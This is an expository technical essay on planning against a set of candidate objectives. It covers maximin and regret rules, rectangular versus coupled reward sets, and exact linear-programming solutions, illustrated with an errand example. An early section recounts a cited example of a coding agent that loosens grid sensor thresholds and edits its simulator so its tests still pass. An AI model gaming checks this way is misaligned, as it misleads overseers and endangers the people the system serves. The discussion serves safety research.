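# Tractability and overconservatism in planning against a set of candidate objectives

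## The planning problem and its three decision rules

In planning against a set of candidate objectives, the planner knows only that the true objective belongs to the candidate set, and looks for behaviour that is acceptable whichever member is the true one. The mathematics comes largely from operations research. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the field to a 1973 paper and dates its growth to the mid-2000s. Most of that work concerns planners who are unsure how the world will respond to their actions. In AI safety, the uncertainty is often about what people want, and a cautious agent might consider several hypotheses about its designer's wishes at once.

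### Why plan over several objectives

The usual alternative is to write down one reward function, which scores states and actions with numbers, and have the agent maximise it. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons why people write reward functions badly. Turning a sense of good and bad into precise numbers is hard. The designer has to supply a number for every state and every action. People also confuse immediate reward with long-term value, since a state can look good only because it leads to other good states.

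Errors of this kind may matter more as agents become more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result like this for objectives that score outcomes. They measure, in bits, how much information the stated objective carries about the true one. Under their conditions, an agent that knows its environment and maximises the stated objective stays above a safety threshold only if the number of bits is very large. The number required grows roughly as the bits needed to identify one safe outcome times the number of fallback outcomes the designer must list in case the preferred ones are unattainable.

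Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who spots either fault can patch it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

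The theorem makes the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning one gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this only by allowing groups of outcomes to share a reward. They discuss limiting capability and continuing to learn preferences as remedies, but do not analyse planning over a candidate set. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a written objective as final. It can instead be treated as evidence, as in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), and the objectives compatible with that evidence then form a candidate set.

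Learning the objective from human behaviour also produces a set of candidates, because several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward functions that fit the data the feasible set. If the data show an expert behaving optimally, the feasible set contains every reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. If the data show that someone prefers one course of events to another, the set excludes every function that ranks them the other way round. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and optimise it as if it were true, without estimating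 the loss if it is false.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that there is no need to identify the reward function exactly if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome. The planning problem is interesting when the candidates disagree about what to do.

### Policies, returns and state-action frequencies

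The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each pair of state and action has a reward $r(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

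A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks a single action each time, while a randomised one may choose among several at random. A stationary policy considers only the current state, whereas a history-dependent policy may also use what happened earlier. In Grand-Clément's definition, the history includes past states and actions but not rewards, so an agent cannot identify the true candidate objective from the rewards it receives.

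The discounted return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $r$ is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

$$R(\pi,r)=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s_k,a_k)\big]$$

This formula adds up rewards period by period. One can also add them up by state and action, and for that one needs the state-action frequencies, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state:

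$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

Swapping the order of summation gives

$$R(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The return is frequency times reward, summed over all pairs. It is therefore linear in the reward, so doubling every reward doubles the return, and adding two reward functions adds their returns. Each candidate objective assigns its own rewards to the pairs, and one of these objectives will apply.

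Not every basket is available, because an agent has to get to a state before it can act there. For each state $s'$, the discounted time spent in it must equal the starting probability plus the discounted inflow from elsewhere:

$$\sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting distribution. These equations and the requirement that no frequency is negative define a polytope, which is a bounded set described by finitely many linear inequalities or equivalently by a list of its corners. The corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. The planner can recover a stationary policy from any point of the polytope by dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total over actions in state $s$. In states the agent never reaches, the policy can be chosen arbitrarily.

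Stationary policies can produce all the frequencies that history-dependent policies can, so a planner who cares only about the return under each candidate objective can ignore history-dependent policies. The polytope depends on the transition probabilities but not on the rewards, so doubt about the objective affects only how the achievable frequencies are valued.

### Three decision rules

We write $\mathcal{R}$ for the candidate set and assume that the transition probabilities are known and that one fixed member of $\mathcal{R}$ is true throughout. Each policy has one return per candidate, so the planner needs a rule for comparing policies. The notation $\mu\cdot r$ means the sum of frequency times reward.

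**Expected value under a prior.** The planner gives each candidate $r_i$ a probability $w_i$ and maximises the average return, $\sum_i w_i\,(\mu\cdot r_i)$. By linearity this equals $\mu\cdot\sum_i w_i r_i$, the return under one averaged reward function. If the agent learns nothing about the candidates while acting, the problem is an ordinary MDP that standard methods can solve, and the difficulty is justifying the prior.

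An agent that follows this rule can still be cautious. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that almost always maximises expected value. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large negative reward. After a long run of high rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. This caution comes from the prior, and the paper contrasts its approach with rules that take the worst case over several priors or reward models.

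**Maximin.** The planner picks the policy whose return under its worst candidate is highest:

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mu\cdot r$$

The worst-case rule uses no probabilities over the candidate objectives. Lazzati and Metelli, who apply the worst case to losses, justify it on the grounds that feedback identifies which reward functions are possible but provides no distribution over them.

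Maximin can require randomisation, which planning for one known reward function never does. An example of Grand-Clément's has one state and two actions. One candidate gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other candidate does the reverse. A policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0. Choosing the action by a fair coin toss each period gives an expected reward of one half per period under both candidates, and no policy guarantees more.

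**Minimax regret.** The regret of a policy under a candidate is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that candidate. The planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\mu}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\Big[\max_{g}\,(g\cdot r)-\mu\cdot r\Big]$$

where $g$ ranges over the same polytope as $\mu$. Regan and Boutilier credit the rule to the statistician Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. It carries a plain guarantee: if the chosen policy's largest regret is $\delta$, then no other policy would have beaten it by more than $\delta$, whichever candidate is true. That guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Lazzati and Metelli, who use the same quantity as their measure of loss in planning, stress that even the best achievable worst-case loss can be too large for safe deployment, in which case the remedy is more feedback.

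Maximin and minimax regret can choose differently when every policy scores badly under some candidate objective. That candidate can determine the choice under maximin even if the policies score almost the same there. Regret excludes losses that no policy could avoid, because it compares each policy with the best achievable under the same candidate. An appendix to *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) gives an example with six policies, A to F, in which the uncertainty is about the environment. Policy B succeeds wherever success is possible. Maximin selects A, which has the better worst case. A uniform prior gives B, C, D, E and F the same expected value of 80, against 75 for A, so it gives no reason to choose B over the other four. Minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The general result behind the example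 requires that such a policy exist and that the gap between success and failure be wide enough.

The rules also differ in what they assume about the scales of the candidates. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward of one candidate adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy under it, because the frequencies of any policy sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This leaves regrets and the ranking by expected value unchanged, but it can change the maximin choice, since the shift may turn a harmless candidate into the worst one. A planner who uses maximin therefore needs a reference point, an outcome that has value zero under every candidate. Multiplying one candidate's rewards by ten can change the choice under all three rules.

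### Rectangular sets, coupled sets and NP-hardness

In a robust MDP, the planner knows only that the rewards or transition probabilities lie in a given uncertainty set. The candidate set is an uncertainty set for rewards. Its shape matters a good deal, which is easiest to see by imagining an adversary who picks the worst candidate after seeing the policy.

A set is sa-rectangular if the adversary can choose the reward for each state-action pair independently. It is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose rewards independently across states but must choose the rewards for all actions in a state together; formally, the set is a Cartesian product of one set per state. In a coupled, or non-rectangular, set, the reward at one state constrains the rewards at others. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) studies sets with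 a single limit on the total distance between the adversary's reward function and a nominal one. When this distance is Euclidean, a larger change at one state leaves less room for changes at the others.

Human objectives tend to be coupled. Someone who dislikes noise dislikes it in every room, so a hypothesis about that person's tastes fixes many rewards at once. A planner can replace a coupled set with its rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. If the possible pairs of rewards at two states form the diagonal of a square, the hull is the whole square. Gadot and colleagues say that the only reason to assume rectangularity is computational, and that the hull can be much larger than the original set when there are many states.

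The technical name for the computational worry is NP-hardness. Computer scientists call a problem efficiently solvable if some algorithm handles every instance in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for any NP-hard problem. One example is finding a round trip through a network of one-way roads that visits each town exactly once. Grand-Clément presents a proof that turns this problem into a robust MDP with uncertain transitions. Towns become states, roads become permitted transitions, and only the starting town gives a reward. The adversary sets the transition probabilities to keep the agent away from the starting town, but the probabilities of entering each town, summed over all the towns the agent might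 come from, must equal one. With $n$ towns, the worst-case return falls to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when a full round trip exists. Since the planner has no choices to make in this MDP, even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard in general. This result concerns the hardest instances, so subclasses may be easy. It also depends on the transitions being uncertain. The return is linear in the rewards but generally not in the transition probabilities, so the proof leaves open how hard it is to plan with unknown rewards.

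### The errand example

We can compare the methods on a small task with two optional errands. In the first state the agent does or skips errand 1, in the second it does or skips errand 2, and then the task ends. The table gives each errand's contribution to the discounted return, which is the sum of these contributions. The reference point is skipping both errands.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C (later variant) |
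|---|---|---|---|
| Errand 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Errand 2 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The basic version contains only A and B. This set is coupled, meaning that if errand 1 is worth +3, errand 2 must be worth −1. The variant adds C, under which both errands do harm. The recommended policy depends on the decision rule, on whether C is in the set, and on whether the planner uses the exact set or a looser description of it.

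The first question is which versions of the planning problem an efficient algorithm can solve. The second is whether those versions make the agent too cautious, so that it gives up large gains, often by doing nothing, even though a better policy is acceptable under every plausible candidate objective.

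## Letting the worst case vary from state to state

Planners usually solve ordinary MDPs by dynamic programming, which breaks a long problem into one small problem per state. The method extends to robust MDPs with rectangular uncertainty sets, and almost all current algorithms for robust MDPs rely on it. In these MDPs, an imagined adversary picks the worst case separately at each state. This makes planning fast, but it makes the agent too cautious when the true objective could not vary independently from state to state.

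### The robust Bellman equation

Dynamic programming works with a value function $v$, which gives the discounted return the agent can expect from each state onwards. When the planner knows the rewards and transition probabilities, the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Since $v$ appears on both sides of this equation, the planner finds it by value iteration. It guesses a value for every state, computes the right-hand side from the guesses, and repeats with the results as new guesses. Each sweep only compares the actions at each state, so the planner doesn't have to enumerate the deterministic stationary policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states.

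In a robust MDP, each member of the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ specifies rewards and transition probabilities for the whole problem. Let $\mathcal{U}_s$ be the local set at state $s$, which contains every combination of rewards and transition probabilities that some member of $\mathcal{U}$ assigns to the actions there. The robust Bellman equation is

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s,\cdot)}\;\min_{(r,P)\in\mathcal{U}_s}\;\sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

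where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each way of mixing the actions, the inner minimisation finds the local rewards and transitions that make the immediate reward plus the discounted future as small as possible. The outer maximisation then selects the mix with the best worst case. Value iteration works as before, with this small max-min problem at each state in place of a comparison of actions.

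If only the rewards are uncertain, the adversary cannot affect where the agent goes next, so the inner minimisation picks the local rewards with the lowest average under the agent's mix of actions. If the transitions are uncertain, the adversary may let the agent have a good reward now in order to steer it towards poor states later. Grand-Clément describes the adversary's task, once the agent's policy is fixed, as an MDP of its own, so finding the worst case for a policy is an ordinary planning problem. In this MDP, the adversary moves through the same states as the agent, its action at each state is a choice from the local set, and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

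The theory took its modern form in the 2000s. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002; journal version 2005) gave each state-action pair its own set of possible transition distributions and proved that all the main results of dynamic programming have robust counterparts under a "rectangularity" condition. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observed that optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in estimated transition probabilities, and reached the same kind of result without tying it to a particular application. Both papers treat what researchers now call sa-rectangular sets. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended the theory to s-rectangular sets, which they named.

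### Why the recursion works

Value iteration converges to a single answer because the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation is a contraction, which means it brings any two sets of guesses closer together. Suppose two sets of guesses differ by at most $d$ at any state. For a fixed mix of actions and a fixed choice by the adversary, the right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma d$, because each one averages the guesses and multiplies the average by $\gamma$. Taking a minimum and then a maximum cannot widen that gap. Each sweep therefore multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $\gamma$. To cut the initial error a hundredfold, 44 sweeps are enough when $\gamma=0.9$, and 459 are enough when $\gamma=0.99$.

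As Grand-Clément points out, the equation has exactly one solution for any compact (closed and bounded) set, whether or not it is rectangular. Rectangularity affects what the solution means. The inner minimisation selects a worst case separately at each state. In a rectangular set, these worst cases always combine into one member of the set, so the computed value is the agent's return in a situation that the planner considers possible. In a coupled set, the worst cases at different states may be incompatible, and the computed value can then be lower than the return under any member.

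The planner can stop once a sweep changes no state's value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. The values are then within $\varepsilon$ of the solution, and the policy that looks best under them loses at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the optimal one. The number of sweeps grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so for a fixed discount factor the total time is polynomial in the size of the problem if the planner can solve the small problem at each state efficiently.

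For most sets in common use, the problem at each state can be solved efficiently. If the local set is a polytope, the problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which efficient algorithms exist. There are also fast methods for sets that limit the distance from an estimate, measured by the largest change, the sum of absolute changes or the Euclidean norm. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion, so robustness adds practically no computing time.

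Rectangularity alone does not make the local problem easy, however. Grand-Clément considers rewards that depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, and lets them be uncertain jointly with the transition probabilities. Evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard in general, even when the uncertainty set is an s-rectangular polytope. This is because the expected reward contains products of uncertain probabilities and uncertain rewards, and minimising such products at a single state can be as hard as finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. The difficulty does not arise when rewards have the form $r(s,a)$.

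### Independence across actions or only across states

In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each action, so the minimisation moves inside the sum. The equation becomes

$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{(r,P)\in\mathcal{U}_{sa}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{U}_{sa}$ is the local set for the pair $(s,a)$. Each action now has a worst-case value that does not depend on how often the agent takes it. A mix of actions is worth the average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

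If the transitions are known, the planner can give every state-action pair the lowest reward that any candidate assigns to it, then solve an ordinary MDP with this pessimistic reward function. This takes about as little computation as planning under uncertainty can. But the pessimistic function may combine the lowest rewards from many candidates, so it may not resemble any of them.

An s-rectangular set keeps the actions at one state linked, which can make randomisation worthwhile. The earlier coin-toss example has a single state, so its set is s-rectangular, and randomising guarantees one half per period. If the adversary can choose each action's reward separately, it can set both to 0, and no policy guarantees anything. Because there is only one state, this loss comes entirely from treating the actions as independent.

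Grand-Clément shows that, when transitions are uncertain, an optimal policy needs to randomise over at most $d+1$ actions at each state, where $d$ is the dimension of the local set. The optimal probabilities can be irrational even in very simple problems, but this matters little in practice because value iteration only approximates the solution.

The two kinds of set also differ in whether they need to be convex, that is, to contain every weighted average of their members. If the transitions are uncertain and an s-rectangular set is not convex, a history-dependent policy may guarantee more than any stationary one, and the recursion finds only the best stationary policy. History-dependent policies have no such advantage with sa-rectangular sets. They also have none when only the rewards are uncertain, because stationary policies can produce every achievable set of state-action frequencies.

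### Which sets dynamic programming can handle

Rectangularity is a strong assumption, and researchers have proposed several weaker ones. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) ask which uncertainty sets allow dynamic programming when rewards are known and transitions are uncertain. They call a set compatible with dynamic programming if the recursion gives the correct worst-case return for every stationary policy, whatever the rewards, starting distribution and discount factor. They prove that among compact convex sets, only the s-rectangular ones, which include the sa-rectangular ones, are compatible.

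The proof goes through a condition that they call simultaneous solvability. Give each state its own linear objective, which scores the transition probabilities out of that state. The condition requires that some single member of the set minimise all these objectives at once, however one chooses them. Now pick any corner of the local set at each state, together with an objective that only this corner minimises. The member that minimises all the objectives must have the chosen corner at every state. Every combination of corners therefore belongs to the set, and convexity fills in everything between them, which makes the set a full product of its local sets. (Corners that no objective singles out require an additional limiting argument.)

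The theorem requires convexity. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example with two uncertain probabilities whose possible values are the four corners of a square and its centre. This set is not rectangular, because it contains the centre but not the midpoints of the sides. It is still compatible, because the centre is never the only minimiser of a linear objective and so never affects the worst case.

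The requirement that the recursion work for all rewards matters more here because it covers rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards have the form $r(s,a)$, some coupled sets of transitions are also compatible. The best-known are r-rectangular sets, in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions that vary independently. Researchers introduced these sets to make robust planning less conservative. Yet Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that whenever a coupled set is compatible in this weaker sense, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return on it as on its rectangular hull. The coupling therefore does not raise the guaranteed return, though it may describe the uncertainty more accurately.

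The theorem concerns transitions, but the recursion can also fail when rewards are coupled across states. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states in which only the immediate reward counts and an unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1 sets the rewards in both. In the first state, the better action gives a reward of $1-t$. In the second, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives $2t-1$. An agent that starts in the second state should play safe, since the risky action could give $-1$. An agent that is equally likely to start in either state does better by taking the risky action half the time in the second. This mix guarantees an expected reward of one quarter, while always playing safe guarantees 0, because a high $t$ lowers the reward in the first state but raises the risky action's reward in the second. The right behaviour in the second state therefore depends on whether the agent might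 have started in the first. The recursion cannot account for this, because it finds one policy for all starting points.

The theorem leaves open whether methods other than dynamic programming can solve problems with coupled sets, as Grand-Clément and colleagues acknowledge. They mention approximation methods and algorithms for sets with special structure, and they recommend looking for coupled sets that other methods can handle efficiently. Their definition also requires the recursion to succeed on every problem, so it may still give the right answer on a particular one. The NP-hardness of planning with coupled transitions is a separate result that does not follow from the failure of dynamic programming.

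### The rectangular hull

A planner with a coupled set can still use dynamic programming by replacing the set with its rectangular hull, which allows every combination of the members' local values across states. The planner does not have to construct the hull, because the robust Bellman equation uses only the local sets, which are the same for the coupled set and its hull. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy this recursion returns the worst case over the hull, whatever set the planner started with. Someone who runs robust value iteration on a coupled set is therefore solving the problem for the hull, perhaps without realising it.

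The resulting guarantee is still valid. The hull contains every member of the original set, so a policy's worst case over the hull is never better than its worst case over the original set. If the recursion gives a worst-case return of 5, the policy will achieve at least 5 under every original candidate. Replacing the set with its hull does harm when it makes a good policy look so bad that the planner rejects it.

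The errand example with candidates A and B shows how this happens. Each errand is worth +3 under one candidate and −1 under the other. The figures are already discounted, so the recursion simply adds them, starting from the end of the task. In the second state, let $x$ be the probability that the agent does errand 2. The value of that state is

$$v_2=\max_{0\le x\le 1}\;\min\{3x,\,-x\}=0$$

The minimum is $-x$, so the best choice is $x=0$, and the agent skips the errand. The problem in the first state is the same with $v_2=0$ added, so the agent skips errand 1 too. The maximin policy on the hull therefore runs no errands and guarantees 0.

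The adversary reached this answer by using candidate B in the first state and candidate A in the second. This is possible because the values of the two errands vary independently in the hull, and each may be −1. The hull's corners are the four possible combinations of these values, and the table gives the return of each deterministic policy under all four.

| Policy | A: errands worth +3, −1 | B: errands worth −1, +3 | Both worth +3 | Both worth −1 |
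|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errand 1 only | +3 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Errand 2 only | −1 | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| Do both | +2 | +2 | +6 | −2 |

Nobody proposed the objectives in the last two columns. Maximin considers only the worst case, so the objective that makes both errands bad decides the outcome, and the one that makes both good has no influence. The deciding objective has the same values as candidate C, which the basic version of the task leaves out. Doing both errands is worth +2 under each of the two objectives the planner considers possible, but its worst case over the hull is −2, the lowest figure in the table.

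The problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose there are ten errands, five worth +3 and five worth −1 under A, with the values reversed under B. Doing all ten is worth +10 under both candidates. The hull now has 1,024 corners, of which only two are real candidates, and under the worst of the others doing everything is worth −10. The recursion's solution is again to do nothing. It solves ten separate problems with two possible values each, which saves it from examining all 1,024 combinations but discards the information that a loss on one errand comes with a gain on another.

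Some uncertainty is rectangular. If a designer typed in the reward for each state separately and may have made unrelated mistakes, every combination of errors is possible. The hull then adds no new candidates, and an agent that does nothing is responding to risks its designer believes are real. With coupled candidates, such as hypotheses about what a person wants, the hull may be the only reason the planner recommends doing nothing, and the only way to find out is to compute the worst case over the original candidates.

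## Maximin planning over coupled objectives by linear programming

A planner who knows the transition probabilities does not need the robust Bellman recursion, which takes a separate worst case at each state. The return under a candidate $r$ is $\mu\cdot r$ however the rewards at different states are coupled, so a linear program can find the exact maximin policy for a list of candidates.

### The program for a list of candidates

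Suppose the candidate set is a list $r_1,\dots,r_K$. The planner adds one unknown, $t$, which stands for the guaranteed return, and solves

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\mu,\,t}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & t\le \mu\cdot r_i \quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,K,\\ & \sum_a \mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',\\ & \mu\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The first line of constraints keeps $t$ at or below the return under every candidate, so maximising $t$ maximises the lowest return. The other constraints are the flow equations, which restrict $\mu$ to frequencies that some policy can produce. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 candidates, the program has 10,001 unknowns and 1,050 constraints besides non-negativity. Ordinary software can easily solve a program of this size, and each additional candidate adds one constraint.

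In the errand example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the probabilities of doing the two errands. The return is $3x_1-x_2$ under A and $-x_1+3x_2$ under B. These returns sum to $2x_1+2x_2$, which is at most 4, so the smaller is at most 2. Doing both errands returns 2 under each candidate, so it is the maximin policy. The recursion's policy of doing nothing guaranteed 0. In the version with ten errands, the exact guarantee is 10.

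If the agent does not see its rewards as it acts, a stationary policy is enough, because stationary policies can produce every achievable vector of frequencies. The policy may have to randomise, but it needs at most $K-1$ actions beyond one per state, counted across all states. This bound follows because a linear program has an optimal solution at a corner, where we can count the constraints that hold with equality. With two candidates, the policy randomises in at most one state.

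The solution can depend on where the agent starts, since $p_0$ appears in the flow equations. It can also be needlessly conservative when several policies tie. For example, if we add to A and B a third candidate under which neither errand matters, doing both errands returns 2, 2 and 0, while doing nothing returns 0 under all three. Both policies have a worst case of 0, so both solve the program, and the software may report either. Grand-Clément proves that some maximin policy is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every candidate and better under one. A second linear program can find such a policy by holding the worst-case return at its maximum and maximising the sum of the returns.

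### When maximin equals minimax

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the unknowns of the dual are a weight $w_i$ for each candidate and a value $v(s)$ for each state:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{w,\,v}\quad & \sum_s p_0(s)\,v(s)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v(s)\ge \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')\quad\text{for every } s,a,\\ & \sum_i w_i=1,\quad w\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

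For fixed weights, the dual is the ordinary planning problem for the averaged reward function $\sum_i w_i r_i$, because the lowest $v$ that satisfies the inequalities is the optimal value function. The full dual also minimizes the best achievable return over the weights. *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (2020) uses a similar program for tasks of fixed length, with any convex set of rewards in place of the weighted averages.

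The dual gives a quick way to check an answer. With equal weights on A and B, each errand is worth +1, so no policy can earn more than 2 under those weights, and therefore none can guarantee more than 2. Doing both errands guarantees 2, so it is optimal.

Maximin equals minimax when the order of the two choices makes no difference, so that

$$\max_{\mu}\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\mu\cdot r=\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\max_{\mu}\mu\cdot r.$$

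Grand-Clément proves this equality for compact convex sets of rewards, as do Gadot and colleagues, but it can fail when the set is only a list of separate rewards. If the adversary had to name A or B before the agent planned, the agent would do only the good errand and earn 3, which is more than the maximin value of 2. The equality holds again once the set includes every weighted average of A and B. Adding these averages doesn't change any policy's worst case, because a policy's return under a weighted average of A and B is the same weighted average of its returns under each. If we plot each reward as a point whose coordinates are the two errands' values, the averages fill the line segment between $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$, which does not include the hull's corner at $(-1,-1)$.

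The equality also means that a maximin policy maximises expected return under the least favourable prior, which is given by the dual weights. A policy that is optimal under that prior need not be maximin, however. In the coin-toss example, the least favourable prior gives both actions the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal under it, but only an even split is maximin.

### Candidate sets given by inequalities

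Feedback often comes as linear inequalities on the reward function $r$. If someone prefers the course of events with frequencies $\mu_1$ to the one with frequencies $\mu_2$, then $\mu_1\cdot r\ge\mu_2\cdot r$. These inequalities, together with bounds on the rewards, define a polytope $\mathcal{R}=\{r: Cr\ge b\}$. Listing its corners may be impractical, because there can be far more corners than inequalities. In the ten-errand example, 20 inequalities describe a hull with 1,024 corners.

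Duality removes the need for a list. For a fixed policy, the worst case is itself a linear program, and its dual is a maximisation:

$$\min_{r:\,Cr\ge b}\mu\cdot r=\max_{y\ge 0,\;C^{\top}y=\mu} b\cdot y$$

The vector $y$ puts a non-negative weight on each inequality. If the weighted left-hand sides sum to the policy's return, the weighted right-hand sides sum to a lower bound on that return, and the largest such bound equals the policy's worst-case return. Since the planner's problem and the dual are both maximisations, they combine into one linear program that maximises $b\cdot y$ over $\mu$ and $y$, subject to $C^{\top}y=\mu$, the flow equations and non-negativity.

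The errands example shows what the weights do. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two errands' values. The averages of A and B satisfy $u_1+u_2=2$ and $-1\le u_1\le 3$. Doing both errands returns $u_1+u_2$, so the equation alone guarantees 2. The rectangular hull drops the equation and keeps only the bounds on each value, so the best lower bound is the sum of $u_1\ge-1$ and $u_2\ge-1$, which is −2.

According to Grand-Clément, the same approach gives a convex program when the set is defined by finitely many convex constraints and strong duality holds. Iterative methods can handle other compact convex sets, and they need only a way to optimise over the set.

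### Rewards consistent with an expert's behaviour

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, apply maximin to a set of objectives inferred from demonstrations. They assume that a state's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, such as terrain types, with unknown weights. A weight vector is consistent with the demonstrations if the expert's policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under it. Several experts can contribute constraints from different environments if the features are the same.

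A small example shows how this aim differs from imitation. An expert takes a route worth 100 under one set of weights and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. With $\varepsilon=25$, both sets of weights are consistent with the expert's choice. Apprenticeship learning, which aims to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate, selects the expert's route. Maximin selects the second route because it guarantees 90 rather than 70.

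The consistent set has one inequality for every policy that might have beaten the expert, which is far too many to list. The algorithm instead uses a separation oracle, a routine that either accepts a proposed weight vector or returns an inequality that it violates. The oracle solves the ordinary MDP with those weights, and if the best policy beats the expert by more than $\varepsilon$, it returns that policy's inequality. The ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for linear programs with too many constraints to write down, then finds the maximin policy in polynomial time. The theorem assumes an exact, polynomial-time MDP solver, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow in practice. For an MDP small enough to write out, a simpler method is to express the expert's near-optimality through the Bellman inequalities, with the value function as extra unknowns, and put everything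 into one linear program of moderate size.

Their faster algorithm is a repeated game. In each round, the agent computes the best policy for the sum of all the weight vectors the adversary has played so far, plus some random noise. The adversary picks the consistent weights that are worst for the sum of the agent's past behaviour, also with noise. After $T$ rounds, the agent's strategy is to draw one of its $T$ policies at random and follow it. With probability at least $1-2\xi$, its guarantee falls short of the true maximin value by at most

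$$\frac{k^2\left(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\right)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. With five features, bringing it below 0.1 with 90 per cent probability takes about ten million rounds, though the algorithm may do better than its bound. The formula contains no discount factor, which can be right only if the accumulated features are scaled so that each is at most about 1. Without rescaling, they can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the error grows with them.

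A more serious difficulty is that the consistent set always contains the zero weight vector, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. No policy can then guarantee a positive return. If the agent can do nothing and score zero under every candidate, doing nothing is a maximin policy, however good the expert's demonstrations are. The set needs another constraint to rule this out, for example that some known policy earns at least a stated amount. The framework of Huang and colleagues allows explicit inequalities of this kind.

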